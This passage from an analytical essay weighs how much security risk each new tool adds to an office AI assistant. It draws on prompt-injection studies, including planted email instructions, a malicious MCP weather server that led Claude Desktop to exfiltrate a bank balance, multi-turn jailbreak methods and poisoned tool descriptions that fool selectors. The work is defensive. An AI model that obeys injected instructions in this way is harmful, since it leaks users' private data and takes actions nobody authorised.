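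- the attack surface, AS, which is the number of visible tools with medium or high risk
- the unauthorised exposure, UE, which is the number of those tools whose authorisation is missing
- the weighted attack surface, WAS, which is the sum of risk(t) over every visible tool t, where risk is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high

The authors chose a weight of 4 so that one high-risk step would count for more than two medium-risk ones, although 3 would also have done that. They sort tools by whether the action is reversible, whether outsiders can see it and whether it transfers value. Sending mail, paying and unlocking the building would probably all be high-risk by these criteria. An assistant that could see all three tools would have an AS of 3 and a WAS of 12, and neither measure would help the manager choose between them.

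The test of the procedure used a simulated office environment with 182 tasks and 100 tools for calendars, email and files. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation to use it. The emails and files for these tasks contained planted malicious instructions, worded in three ways. The agent was a simple program that obeyed any planted instruction if it could see the necessary tool, so the experiment measured the effect of tool visibility alone.

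| Tools the agent could see | AS per step | WAS per step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| Ten closest keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Tools it had the inputs to run | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| Next tool needed for the task | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Next tool needed, if authorised | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five arrangements. The table also shows that the size of the attack surface only loosely tracks the danger. Showing the agent only the tools that matched keywords cut the attack surface by 90% but stopped none of the attacks, because the tools the attacker wanted were still among them. Adding the authorisation check lowered the count only from 0.20 to 0.18 but stopped all the remaining attacks. The attacks depended on whether the attacker's chosen tool was visible when the agent read the instruction.

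The researchers repeated the comparison between the last two arrangements with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. On every model, attacks succeeded 25% of the time without the check and never succeeded with it. The results were probably identical partly because the software forced the model to pick a tool where possible, usually from a very short list, which left little room for a cautious model to refuse. Agents used about 17% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the check, because they sometimes had to take an extra step to get authorisation.

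The procedure also depends on a setting, λ, that controls how far the agent will go to avoid dangerous tools. It chooses the sequence of tools with the lowest value of

number of steps + λ × total risk of the tools used

At λ = 2, the paper's preferred setting, a high-risk tool counts as eight extra steps. At λ = 0.5, it counts as only two. With this lower setting, the procedure chose short routes through dangerous tools, then stopped because it lacked authorisation for them. It remained safe but failed half the tasks that needed an authorised high-risk action.

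The protection works only if an attacker cannot forge the authorisation. In the simulation, reading an email could confirm the recipient of a reply, on the assumption that the tool took the address from verified data, not the text of the email. If the text could set that confirmation, an injected instruction could unlock the mail tool and then use it. The check also does not help once a tool has proper authorisation, since an attacker might still change the amount of a payment the manager has approved.

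Another weakness of AS and WAS as measures of marginal risk is that they give reading tools a score of zero, even though injected instructions arrive through those tools. If the manager connected the payment assistant to the open web, neither number would change. Manadhata and Wing's method would at least count the web as a new channel. The manager should therefore probably keep two lists, one of the places where strangers' text can reach the assistant and one of the actions it can take.

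### What comes with a tool

These measures assume that a payment tool can only make payments. But the manager may get the tool by installing an MCP server that someone else wrote, and that server may be able to do much more.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP plugins from an online marketplace. They looked for commands that use four kinds of resource:

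| Resource | Plugins that use it | Share of all plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

Many of these plugins need such access to do their job, and an attacker can't necessarily reach every command in the code. The scan shows what the plugins could do, not how many are unsafe. In one case the researchers examined by hand, a plugin for publishing blog posts ran commands on the user's computer without properly checking its input. An attacker could add their own commands and reach source code and passwords, so a manager who installed the plugin just to publish posts would also have taken on that risk.

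Li and colleagues also concluded that less popular plugins are more likely to contain dangerous commands, but their table seems to suggest the opposite. It attributes 1,837 "API calls" to plugins with at most ten stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, far more than to any other group. However, the totals for all the groups add up to 2,562, the number of plugins studied, so the table appears to count plugins rather than calls, and most plugins are unpopular. If so, 45% of the least popular plugins use system resources, compared with 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars. So popularity doesn't indicate that a plugin has few powers, although popular plugins may still have more careful authors.

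A firm can audit an MCP server before installing it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a program that searches a server's code and tool descriptions for signs of risky powers. The program can also run the server in a sealed environment, send it hostile input and record what it does. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search flagged only two, because the other seven were written in JavaScript, which it could not read. Running the servers exposed risky behaviour in all nine.

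That is a good reason to watch what a tool does rather than rely on its description. But the test included no safe servers, so it does not measure how often the program raises false alarms. Five of the nine servers received the same score, 60.7 out of 100, even though their flaws ranged from outdated software to hidden instructions. The score seems to reflect what a server can do in general more than what is wrong with it. On a separate collection of 491 examples of attacks through tool descriptions, the program detected risky powers in 367 but rated over 90% of the collection as low risk, so a manager who acted only on high scores would have missed those attacks.

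Some MCP servers let anyone who finds them use their tools. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026, confirmed 640 and ran security tests on 414. Of those tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access to an account, but a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. Padilla counted the servers that required no credentials in only one of the searches, and found 106 of 464 (23%).

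Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands on the server's computer without logging in. These are close to the worst case for the damage potential-effort ratio, which is the most damage for the least effort. The tests led to 68 vulnerability reports. In one case, a document-processing server would fetch any web address it received, including an internal address where cloud computers can get their own access keys. Padilla inferred this from the response time, which jumped from 0.3 to 11.9 seconds, and did not collect any keys.

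Three days after the search on 21 July, 193 of the 464 servers it found had disappeared, but only nine of the 41 with the most serious problems had, so the dangerous ones seem to last longer. The search did not cover servers that run only on their user's own computer, which may be the majority. It also found only a small part of the internet-facing servers, estimated at more than 21,000 from another scan in May. The percentages therefore describe the servers that Padilla could find and test, and may not hold for a payment server from the firm's bank.

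An open server that the office already runs is part of the baseline. But if the new tool comes with its own open server, granting the tool introduces the weakness, so the manager cannot cite it as a reason to think the tool adds little risk.

### Scoring the office assistant's three tools

Suppose the manager now wants to rank the three candidate tools by their damage potential-effort ratios. All the numbers in this example are invented. The manager gives a damage score of 3 to sending mail, 5 to unlocking the door and 10 to paying invoices.

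The effort an attack takes depends on who can get the assistant to use each tool. Anyone who can write to the shared mailbox might get the assistant to send a message. The door tool works only for visitors the firm has registered, so an attacker would have to get registered first. The payment tool pays only approved suppliers, which the manager considers the hardest status to obtain. The mail tool therefore takes the least effort to attack, followed by the door tool and then the payment tool, but the manager still needs numbers.

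Three analysts agree on the order but choose different scales. One uses 1, 2 and 3. Another uses 3, 4 and 5, keeping the lower scores for openings even easier to use than the mailbox. The third uses 1, 3 and 9 because she thinks each level is three times as hard as the one before.

| Tool | Damage | Ratio with effort 3, 4, 5 | Ratio with effort 1, 2, 3 | Ratio with effort 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
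| Send mail | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unlock the door | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Pay invoices | 10 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The 3, 4, 5 scale ranks payment as the most dangerous tool and mail as the least. The 1, 3, 9 scale reverses that ranking, and the 1, 2, 3 scale ranks the door as the least dangerous. The rankings differ only because the scales do, since every column uses the same information about the office.

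The problem is that the scores are ordinal, meaning that they record an order but not the distances between levels. Dividing one score by another treats the distances as real. The example also shows what the manager would need to find out. Payment ranks above mail whenever

d(payment)/d(mail) > e(payment)/e(mail)

With damage scores of 10 and 3, the left side is about 3.3. The manager then has to judge whether becoming an approved supplier is more than 3.3 times as hard as writing to the mailbox. That is still hard to answer, but it is at least an empirical question. The manager could make the ratio firmer by estimating damage in pounds, much as Tamimi and Lee used kilowatts.

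Some comparisons do not depend on which numbers the analysts choose, as long as the numbers keep the same order. A mail tool that can write only to colleagues can do less damage than one that can write to anyone, and is no easier to abuse, so its ratio is lower. The same is true of a payment tool with a spending limit compared with one without. The metric is therefore more reliable for deciding how to restrict a tool than for choosing between a tool that pays invoices and one that opens doors.

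### How far to trust the totals

An attack surface measures the opportunity for attack, but the formula for marginal risk needs probabilities and harms. Howard and colleagues considered it an advantage that their method did not require attack probabilities, which are hard to estimate. As a result, there is no standard way to convert a payment tool's ratio of 3.3 into a chance of losing money. A thief may ignore a tool with a large ratio and attack one with a small ratio because it is the only way to reach a large sum.

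A smaller surface can also be less secure. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, point out that removing security software reduces the attack surface without necessarily improving security. An email scanner, for example, opens every attachment that strangers send and often runs with high privileges, so it would add a lot to the attack surface total. Removing it would lower the total but let more malicious attachments reach the staff. Similarly, a tool that looks up a supplier's bank details before each payment gives the assistant one more source of outside data, but it may stop a fraudulent invoice. None of these totals includes what a tool prevents, so the manager has to count that separately.

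Pendleton and colleagues discuss another proposal, which is to count only the part of the attack surface that attackers have used. This would keep hundreds of theoretical openings from outweighing the few that matter. It suits the study of past incidents, but as they note, attackers may later use an opening they have so far ignored. The objection is stronger for a new tool, which has no history of attacks, so the payment tool would score zero on the day the manager grants it.

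Usage logs can still help after the manager has granted a power. Dehghantanha proposes measures that analysts can calculate from agent logs, including an "Unsafe Action Rate". Logs would also show which tools the assistant never uses. If it has not unlocked a door in six months, the manager can withdraw that power and lose almost nothing.

Defenders of attack surface metrics can reply that many of these complaints concern uses the metrics were never suited to. Howard and colleagues designed theirs to compare closely related systems, ideally two versions of one system in the same environment. Comparing the office assistant with and without a payment tool fits that design. Openings that stay the same cancel out, even if the manager has scored them inaccurately. The difference consists of the new tool's ratio, any new channels and data items, and any changes the grant makes to the old ones.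 The manager can see all of these without calculating a total for the whole firm.

This reply seems right, and it makes the metric a good checklist for a grant. The manager would use it to ask what privileges the payment server runs with, who can send it data, and which files it can read. But because the metric cancels out everything else, the payment tool adds the same ratio whether or not thieves already have another route to the money. The metric can therefore overstate the added risk when routes overlap. It can also understate the risk when the new tool makes an old one more dangerous.

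The reply also relies on Howard and colleagues' stated assumption that both versions face the same threats. This is reasonable for two releases of Windows, but less so for an assistant that could only read calendars and mail last week and can now pay invoices, because the new ability may attract thieves who had no use for the old assistant.

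## How tools already granted change the risk of the next one

The risk of a payment tool depends heavily on the assistant's other tools, but an attack surface count gives it the same score regardless of them. Suppose the office manager is considering one tool that opens the firm's private files and another that sends mail. With only the file tool, a malicious email might get the assistant to read a contract, but the text would go no further than the manager's screen. With only the mail tool, the email might get the assistant to send out something embarrassing, but nothing more secret than the staff calendars. With both tools, the same email might get it to send the contract to a competitor.

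### Why the risks of single tools do not add up

Say the file tool alone would add £50 a year to the firm's expected losses, the mail tool alone £100, and the two together £900. Someone who assessed each tool separately and added the results would get £150 and miss the other £750. That missing amount is the interaction between the tools. For any two tools a and b, and an assistant that already has the powers in S,

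interaction = R(S with a and b) − R(S with a) − R(S with b) + R(S)

If an assistant already has one tool, the marginal risk of granting a second is what it would be without the first, plus the interaction between the two. So the mail tool adds £100 of risk to an assistant that cannot open private files, and £850 to one that can.

Tools already granted can also lower the risk that the next one adds. A tool that checks suppliers' bank details makes a payment tool safer. A second payment tool that draws on the same account may add little risk, because a thief who empties the account through one tool leaves nothing to take through the other.

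To predict whether an existing tool raises or lowers the added risk of the next one, it helps to ask whether the thief needs both tools or can use either. If either will do, the added risk is p(1 − q), as with the second route to the same asset earlier, where p is the chance of theft by the new route and q the chance by the old one. If p is 5%, raising q from 20% to 40% lowers the added risk from 4 percentage points to 3. If the thief needs both tools, with chance q of succeeding at the first step and p at the second, no loss is possible until the new tool allows the second step. The added risk is then the whole yearly chance of a loss, pq, and the same rise in q doubles it from 1 percentage point to 2.

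An existing weakness can make a new tool add either less risk or more. If criminals can already take the firm's money by forging invoices, that is some reason to think a payment tool adds less risk than it seems to. But if strangers can already plant instructions in the assistant's mailbox, a payment tool would let them use those instructions to take money, so the worse the mailbox problem is, the more risk the tool adds. People who say "we are already vulnerable" often mean both kinds of weakness at once.

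### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The software developer Simon Willison gave the name *lethal trifecta* to three properties that together let an outsider steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The untrusted content carries the thief's instructions, the private data is what the thief steals, and the outward communication sends it to the thief. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

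Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for people who build agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties within a single session should not run on its own. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

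Property C is broader than the trifecta's outward communication. Paying an invoice or unlocking a door doesn't have to reveal any secrets, but the Rule of Two covers both actions because they change something.

Meta illustrates the rule with an agent that reads a user's inbox and writes replies. A spam email could get it to forward private messages to a stranger. The developer could prevent this by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, running it where it has no real private data, or requiring a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient.

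The office assistant already has two of the properties, because it reads a mailbox that anyone can write to and sees the staff's calendars. Sending mail, paying suppliers and unlocking doors would each give it property C, so the rule doesn't allow it to use any of these tools unattended. The manager might still automate invoice payments by using a separate session that reads only purchase orders the staff entered, not the mailbox.

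An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. Meta's example is an agent that first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to those systems. The reverse order would be dangerous because text from the internal systems would still be in the model's input when the agent went online.

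Willison likes the general approach but objects to treating the pair A and C as safe, because an agent that takes untrusted input and has the power to change things can do harm even if it holds no private data. Meta had written that an injection against such an agent would have "no meaningful impact", giving the example of an agent in a test environment, where that is plausible. But if the manager took away the office assistant's calendars and gave it the door tool, it would have no private data to leak and could still be tricked by a malicious email into unlocking the door for a burglar.

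A defender of the rule can answer that B includes sensitive systems and a door lock is surely one, so the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. This answer works, but the manager must still decide which systems are sensitive, which is much of the judgement the rule was supposed to make easier. The answer also doesn't cover harm to other people. Meta's example of an A and C agent is a research assistant that can fill in forms and send many requests to any web address. An outsider who gained control of it could bother many strangers without touching its user's data.

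Meta acknowledges several other limits. The rule does not address spam, the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of prompt injection, such as a false statement in a summary. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail if the user approves a warning without reading it. Some useful agents are also meant to run in the background without waiting for approval. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

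### When the last tool gets all the blame

The trifecta creates a problem for anyone who judges tools one at a time. Suppose a second firm has a new assistant with no tools, and three departments each want one. The tools would let it read strangers' mail, open private files and send mail. With all three, thieves would cost the firm an expected £3,000 a year. With any two or fewer, they would cost it nothing. The firm can grant the tools in six orders:

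| Order of the grants | Marginal risk of reading strangers' mail | Marginal risk of opening private files | Marginal risk of sending mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, open, send | £0 | £0 | £3,000 |
| Read, send, open | £0 | £3,000 | £0 |
| Open, read, send | £0 | £0 | £3,000 |
| Open, send, read | £3,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Send, read, open | £0 | £3,000 | £0 |
| Send, open, read | £3,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Average | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

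The whole £3,000 falls on whichever tool is granted last. Under a rule that limits the marginal risk of each grant, the firm would approve the first two requests without discussion and refuse the third. The department that asked last would lose out, even if its tool was the most useful.

The bottom row of the table is the Shapley value of each tool. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among the members of a coalition, and it can divide a joint risk in the same way. The Shapley value of tool i is its marginal risk averaged over every order in which the tools could arrive. An equivalent formula goes through sets of tools instead of orders:

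φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ R(T with i) − R(T) ]

Here n is the number of tools, T runs over every set of tools that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of tools in T. The tool that sends mail makes a difference only when added to the set containing both other tools. That set's weight is 2! × 0! / 3!, or one-third, so the tool's Shapley value is a third of £3,000, or £1,000.

The shares need not be equal. Suppose that reading strangers' mail and sending mail could already cost the firm £600 a year without private files, because outsiders could get the assistant to send fraudulent messages to customers. This is the pair Willison worries about. The loss with all three tools is still £3,000, but the Shapley values now divide it into £1,100 each for reading and sending and £800 for opening private files. The file tool's share is smaller because the fraudulent messages don't require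 it.

Shapley values share out a total, and a manager who treated them as forecasts would make bad decisions. In the first version of the example, withdrawing any one of the tools would save the full £3,000, three times its Shapley value. The decision about the third request should therefore use the ordinary marginal risk of £3,000. The firm should compare that figure with the value of the least useful of the three tools, because withdrawing that tool would prevent the theft just as well as refusing the newest. Shapley values are more suitable for dividing a fixed risk budget among departments, so that no department is penalised for having asked last.

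They also take a lot of work to calculate. An assistant with 20 tools has more than a million possible sets of them, and nobody will estimate a yearly loss for each. Sorting the tools by the properties they supply makes this manageable, since properties A, B and C have only eight combinations. The drawback is that a tool for reading the lunch menu and a tool for reading the payroll might end up in the same group.

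### Dangerous combinations of ordinary tools

Few tools or servers supply the whole trifecta on their own. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers and looked for those that fetch text an outsider could have written, read private data, or send data out. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its answers. When the team ran the 5,666 tools that looked risky, 1,062 proved to have at least one of the three capabilities, and only two had all three.

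The results for whole servers were similar:

| Capabilities confirmed on the server | Number of servers |
|---|---|
| Fetching outside text only | 121 |
| Reading private data only | 149 |
| Sending data out only | 89 |
| Two of the three | 7 |
| All three | 2 |

(The rows add up to 368, whereas the paper reports 370 servers with at least one capability. The gap is too small to matter here.)

A reviewer who looked at one server at a time and rejected only those with all three capabilities would reject two of the 1,360. But firms install several servers. Based on these counts, a firm that picked servers at random from this collection would have about a 0.15% chance of ending up with all three capabilities with one server, 4% with five, 21% with ten and 60% with twenty. Real choices are not random, and an office that wants web search, file access and email would have all three capabilities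 after installing three servers. The counts are probably also too low, because about 30% of the servers needed outside accounts that were hard for the researchers to obtain.

An attempted theft can fail even when an agent has all three capabilities. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten sets of three tools, mostly popular ones, and attacked each set ten times. Nine sets combined tools from different servers, and one used a single server. The agent ran in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, using its default model and with no person approving the steps. Of the 100 attacks, 36 succeeded. The most vulnerable set leaked private data in eight of its ten attacks, and only one set never leaked any.

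The set that never leaked could fetch web pages, read work plans and publish the names of music collections. The researchers think this was because the tools were so unrelated that using them together made no sense in the task. If they are right, a manager has more reason to worry about a mailbox, a contracts folder and an outgoing mail account than about three unrelated tools that look just as risky on a list. With only ten sets, though, this explanation is plausible but not established.

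The choice of model made a larger difference. The researchers ran one set of tools with several models in five programs, making five attempts with each of three versions of the attack. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in every program the researchers tried them in, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing in 75 attempts each. A true success rate of about 4% could still produce no leaks in 75 attempts, and an attacker who prepared for one of those two models might do better. The program also mattered for some models. GPT-4.1 leaked data in one of 15 attempts in Cursor but nine of 15 in Codex.

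In the earlier formula, the trifecta makes a theft possible, and the model determines how often the injected instruction gets through. A better model lowers the marginal risk of the last tool, but it doesn't make the order in which the tools were granted any more relevant.

Data can also travel between tools that have no connection with each other. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) connected two MCP servers to Anthropic's Claude Desktop. One could read the balance of an author's Monzo bank account. The other gave weather forecasts, but the researchers had altered it to behave maliciously. When the user asked for a forecast, the assistant looked up the bank balance and passed it to the weather server, which sent the balance, the user's location and the time to an outside web address.

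The weather server could not contact the bank, and the banking server would not normally have contacted the thief, but the assistant could pass data between them. Following malicious instructions from the weather server, it took private data from the banking server and sent it out through the weather server. Someone assessing the weather server alone would probably have seen a harmless source of forecasts.

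The demonstration proves that this route exists but provides little evidence of how often it would work. It was a single run, and the program asked the user to approve each step, including the one that sent the data out. The user was one of the researchers and wanted the attack to succeed. Another user might have questioned why a weather forecast required a bank balance, although people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

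Croce and South say that each new server expands the attack surface exponentially, but that is true only if one counts chains of every possible length. An assistant with ten servers has 45 pairs, and an eleventh server adds ten more pairs and 45 new groups of three. These numbers grow fast, but slower than exponentially, and most of the new groups are of no use to a thief. A reviewer needs to check the eleventh server against the other ten, which somebody could finish in an afternoon.

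### Seven agents in a laboratory

A laboratory study of OpenClaw, the open-source agent, reports a much steeper rise in risk. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 800 attack trials on each arrangement of the system. The attacks succeeded in 24% of trials with one agent and 86% with seven.

These agents are AI models working in parallel, not tools. Each reads the input and proposes an action, and the system carries out an action if any of them proposes it. The study used three models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick, so a group of seven must have contained repeated copies. It is unclear which mixture produced the 86%.

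If each agent has a chance p of falling for an attack, and the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of n agents fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.24 and n = 7, this gives 1 − 0.76⁷, or about 0.85. Independent failures therefore explain nearly all of the rise, and the same is true of the smaller groups:

| Number of agents | Success rate reported by Jamshidi and colleagues | Rate if agents fail independently |
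|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

So the attacker simply had seven chances instead of one, and nothing in these figures suggests that the agents made each other easier to fool. By the formula, each extra agent adds less risk than the one before, with the second adding about 18 percentage points and the seventh only 5. In the trifecta, by contrast, all of the risk comes with the third tool.

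The close fit is a little surprising, because copies of one model reading the same messages would normally tend to fail on the same ones, which would keep the combined rate below what the formula gives. Software weaknesses often cluster too, as *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) found in 222 open-source MCP servers. Jamshidi and colleagues state the formula before presenting their observed rates. They also report that the three models, taken separately, fell for between 31% and 37% of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with 24% for a single agent.

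For the office, the study applies mainly to permissions that give an attacker more attempts at the same attack. If the assistant read seven public mailboxes instead of one, the formula might give a reasonable first estimate. It would not help the manager predict what happens when an assistant that can already pay invoices also gets a key to the front door.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tested safeguards, including rules about which actions the system may carry out and filters on what it executes. The safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks by an average of 10 percentage points. The rate fell from 37% to 28% for GPT-5.2, from 31% to 19% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 35% to 22% for Llama-4-Maverick. Performance suffered modestly, with the share of legitimate tasks completed falling from 93% to 89% and the median delay rising from 420 to 468 milliseconds.

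A reduction of that size helps much less in a group where any agent can trigger an action. If it lowered the failure rate for one agent from 24% to 14%, at least one of seven independent agents would still fail in 65% of trials. The reduction is also an average, and the effect varied widely by type of attack. The study's risk score fell by 0.15 for the type that the safeguards handled best, but rose by 0.01 for hidden instructions, the type that the office assistant would find in its mailbox.

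The paper also reports a version in which at least half of the agents had to propose an action before the system would carry it out. With seven agents, attacks succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 86% under the looser rule. Requiring agreement must help to some extent, since any attack that fools four agents would also succeed under the looser rule. But 48% cannot be right if each agent fails 24% of the time. Seven such agents average 7 × 0.24 = 1.68 failures per trial. Since a majority needs at least four failures, it can occur in at most 1.68 / 4, or 42%, of trials, however the failures cluster. If the agents failed independently, the rate would be only about 6%. The paper even lists as a limitation that its analysis considered only the looser rule. It is safer to disregard these particular numbers.

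### Experiments in which more tools did not mean more risk

In experiments that changed the set of tools, agents with more tools were not always easier to misuse. This suggests that not every added tool gives an attacker more to work with.

In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) studied attacks in which an agent's own user tries over several messages to talk the model into harmful behaviour, unlike prompt injection, where the instructions come from an outsider. They tested 200 harmful behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, using three established attack methods, first in plain conversation and then with simulated tools.

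| Attack method | Success without tools | Success with tools | Behaviours gained with tools | Behaviours lost with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

Tools made ActorAttack succeed more often and Crescendo and X-Teaming less often. The increase could easily be chance, because if tools made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 32 would still occur about three times in ten. The two decreases are too large to be chance. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupted the long conversations that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on.

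Even where the total fell, the attacker succeeded with some behaviours that had failed without tools. So testing a model in conversation is a poor guide to which requests it will refuse once it has tools. Risk can also rise while the success rate falls, because a model with tools can carry out what a model without them can only describe. For X-Teaming, expected harm would still rise if the average successful attack did at least 37% more damage with tools than without.

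Another study suggests that a large set of tools can temporarily hinder an attacker. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) designed attacks that get an agent to choose a malicious tool. They tuned one attack on an agent with three tools, then tried it on agents with more. They also tuned versions with larger tool sets included.

| Tools available to the agent | Success when tuned on three tools | Success when tuned with larger sets |
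|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |
| 8 | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 0% | 67% |

The attack tuned on an agent with three tools never succeeded against one with 20. After retuning, it succeeded two-thirds of the time. Extra tools therefore protect an agent mainly from attackers who don't know about them, and an attacker could often find out, because many firms that buy the same assistant will have much the same tools. The evidence is thin, since Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison on one small model in one scenario. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so each is probably based on about six attempts.

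Both studies varied the number of tools without asking whether the additional ones were useful to the attacker. A small pilot by Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, gets closer to that question. In a simulated workplace with 42 tools for billing, files, human resources and similar jobs, malicious instructions reached the agent through the results of its tools. Rai ran 108 attacks on each of three arrangements:

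- An agent that could see every tool carried out the attacker's goal in 14.8% of runs.
- An agent that searched the catalogue and wrote short programs to use the tools did so in 9.3%.
- An agent that also wrote programs, but saw only about 2.4 tools chosen for the task by a separate model, never did.

Rai calls the zero "largely structural", because the tools that the attacker needed were usually not available. The agent had not become better at recognising an attack. In the earlier simulation of an office with 100 tools, attacks likewise succeeded only when the agent could see the tool that the attacker wanted. Rai's pilot used one model and six tasks, so it cannot establish how low the true rate is. In the main experiment, the same model completed 98.3% of 119 tasks with the small selection and 99.2% when it could search the whole catalogue, so the restriction barely reduced the completion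 rate.

A tool that the assistant has been granted but cannot access during a task cannot be combined with other tools in that task. The manager could grant all three requested tools and still withhold the payment tool whenever the assistant is reading the shared mailbox. The marginal risk of the next tool would then depend much more on which tools are available in the same session than on how many the assistant has been granted in total.

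The weak point is the selector that chooses the tools. Rai added one malicious tool to the catalogue, with a description written to get it chosen. A general-purpose language model selected it in all 39 test tasks, and a smaller model trained to select tools still chose it in 62% of them. With two milder descriptions, the general-purpose model never chose it. Rai concludes that nobody should treat a selector's output as authorisation. In the office, the selector could choose which tools the assistant sees for each job, but a fixed rule that no email can influence should determine whether the assistant may ever have the payment tool and the mailbox at the same time.

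## What attackers spend and what they gain

A payment tool that a stranger could abuse costs the firm nothing until a stranger takes the trouble to abuse it. For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth making if

p × G > C

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and C is the cost, including time and the danger of arrest. If a fake invoice has a 30% chance of bringing in £10,000, a thief can expect £3,000 from it on average, and will send it only if it costs less than that. Attackers ignore most of the weaknesses they could use because they fail this test. That fact supports some versions of the "already vulnerable" argument and undermines others.

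### Careless users who come to no harm

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research ask why careless people don't lose their accounts all the time, as they should if security is only as strong as its weakest link. One survey they cite found that 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%.

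Their explanation is that most attackers on the internet don't study one victim and look for the weakest link. They try one method on a huge number of people, and it has to pay for itself over all of them. The expected profit from trying a method on N users is

U = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

Here s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, p₁ is the chance that the first user falls for it, G₁ is what the attacker would take from that user, and C(N) is the cost of reaching everyone, including those on whom the method fails.

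Suppose that 1% of users have the bad habit of using their dog's name as a banking password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of users, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If 100 attackers try this, they all get into the same account and have to share the money. An account holding $100 is therefore worth, on average, a millionth of a dollar per person tried to each attacker. Dog owners with this habit escape because too few people share it to make the attack worthwhile.

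An attack can also fail to pay because the average victim has too little to steal, the bank catches most of the fraud, or an easier attack is available. Florêncio and Herley's example of an easier attack is the closest thing in this literature to a sound "already vulnerable" argument. Researchers had found a way to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen European card without the right PIN. But European shops also took American cards, which had no PIN protection, so thieves had little reason to use the new method.

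Calculations like these go out of date when costs change. Florêncio and Herley estimated that a thousand stolen Facebook passwords would give a thief only a one in ten chance of opening a single bank account. Criminals have since profited from reused passwords by using software to try them on hundreds of other sites, including shops and airlines. In conference slides, Overson priced 100,000 login attempts at $199, most of it for getting past the puzzles meant to block software. The stolen passwords were free. Between 0.2% and 2% of attempts succeeded, and an account was worth from a couple of dollars to more than $150. Even at the bottom of both ranges, the thief earns about twice what the attack costs.

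### Mass attacks and attacks on one victim

Some attacks cost barely more as the number of victims grows, while others take work on each victim. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compared the two using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same money would have paid for an hour's work on each of 386 people at the American minimum wage.

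In an experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for phishing emails tailored to them, compared with 16% for generic ones. But a success rate 4.5 times as high does not make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. The targeted attacker has to find victims with far more to steal, which works only if wealth is concentrated in a few hands and visible to outsiders. Most people, and probably most small firms, have too little to steal to justify an hour of an attacker's time.

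Finding the right victims is also expensive. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the example of an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts when only one target in 10,000 would yield a profit. That attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. For comparison, after decades of work on the test, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to be positive in a woman with breast cancer as in one without.

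An office assistant might reveal which firms use it. If it answers mail in a recognisable style or names its maker in the signature, a thief can send thousands of firms a harmless question and list those whose replies came from the assistant. A firm's manager could make this harder by removing the signature, though the style would be more difficult to hide.

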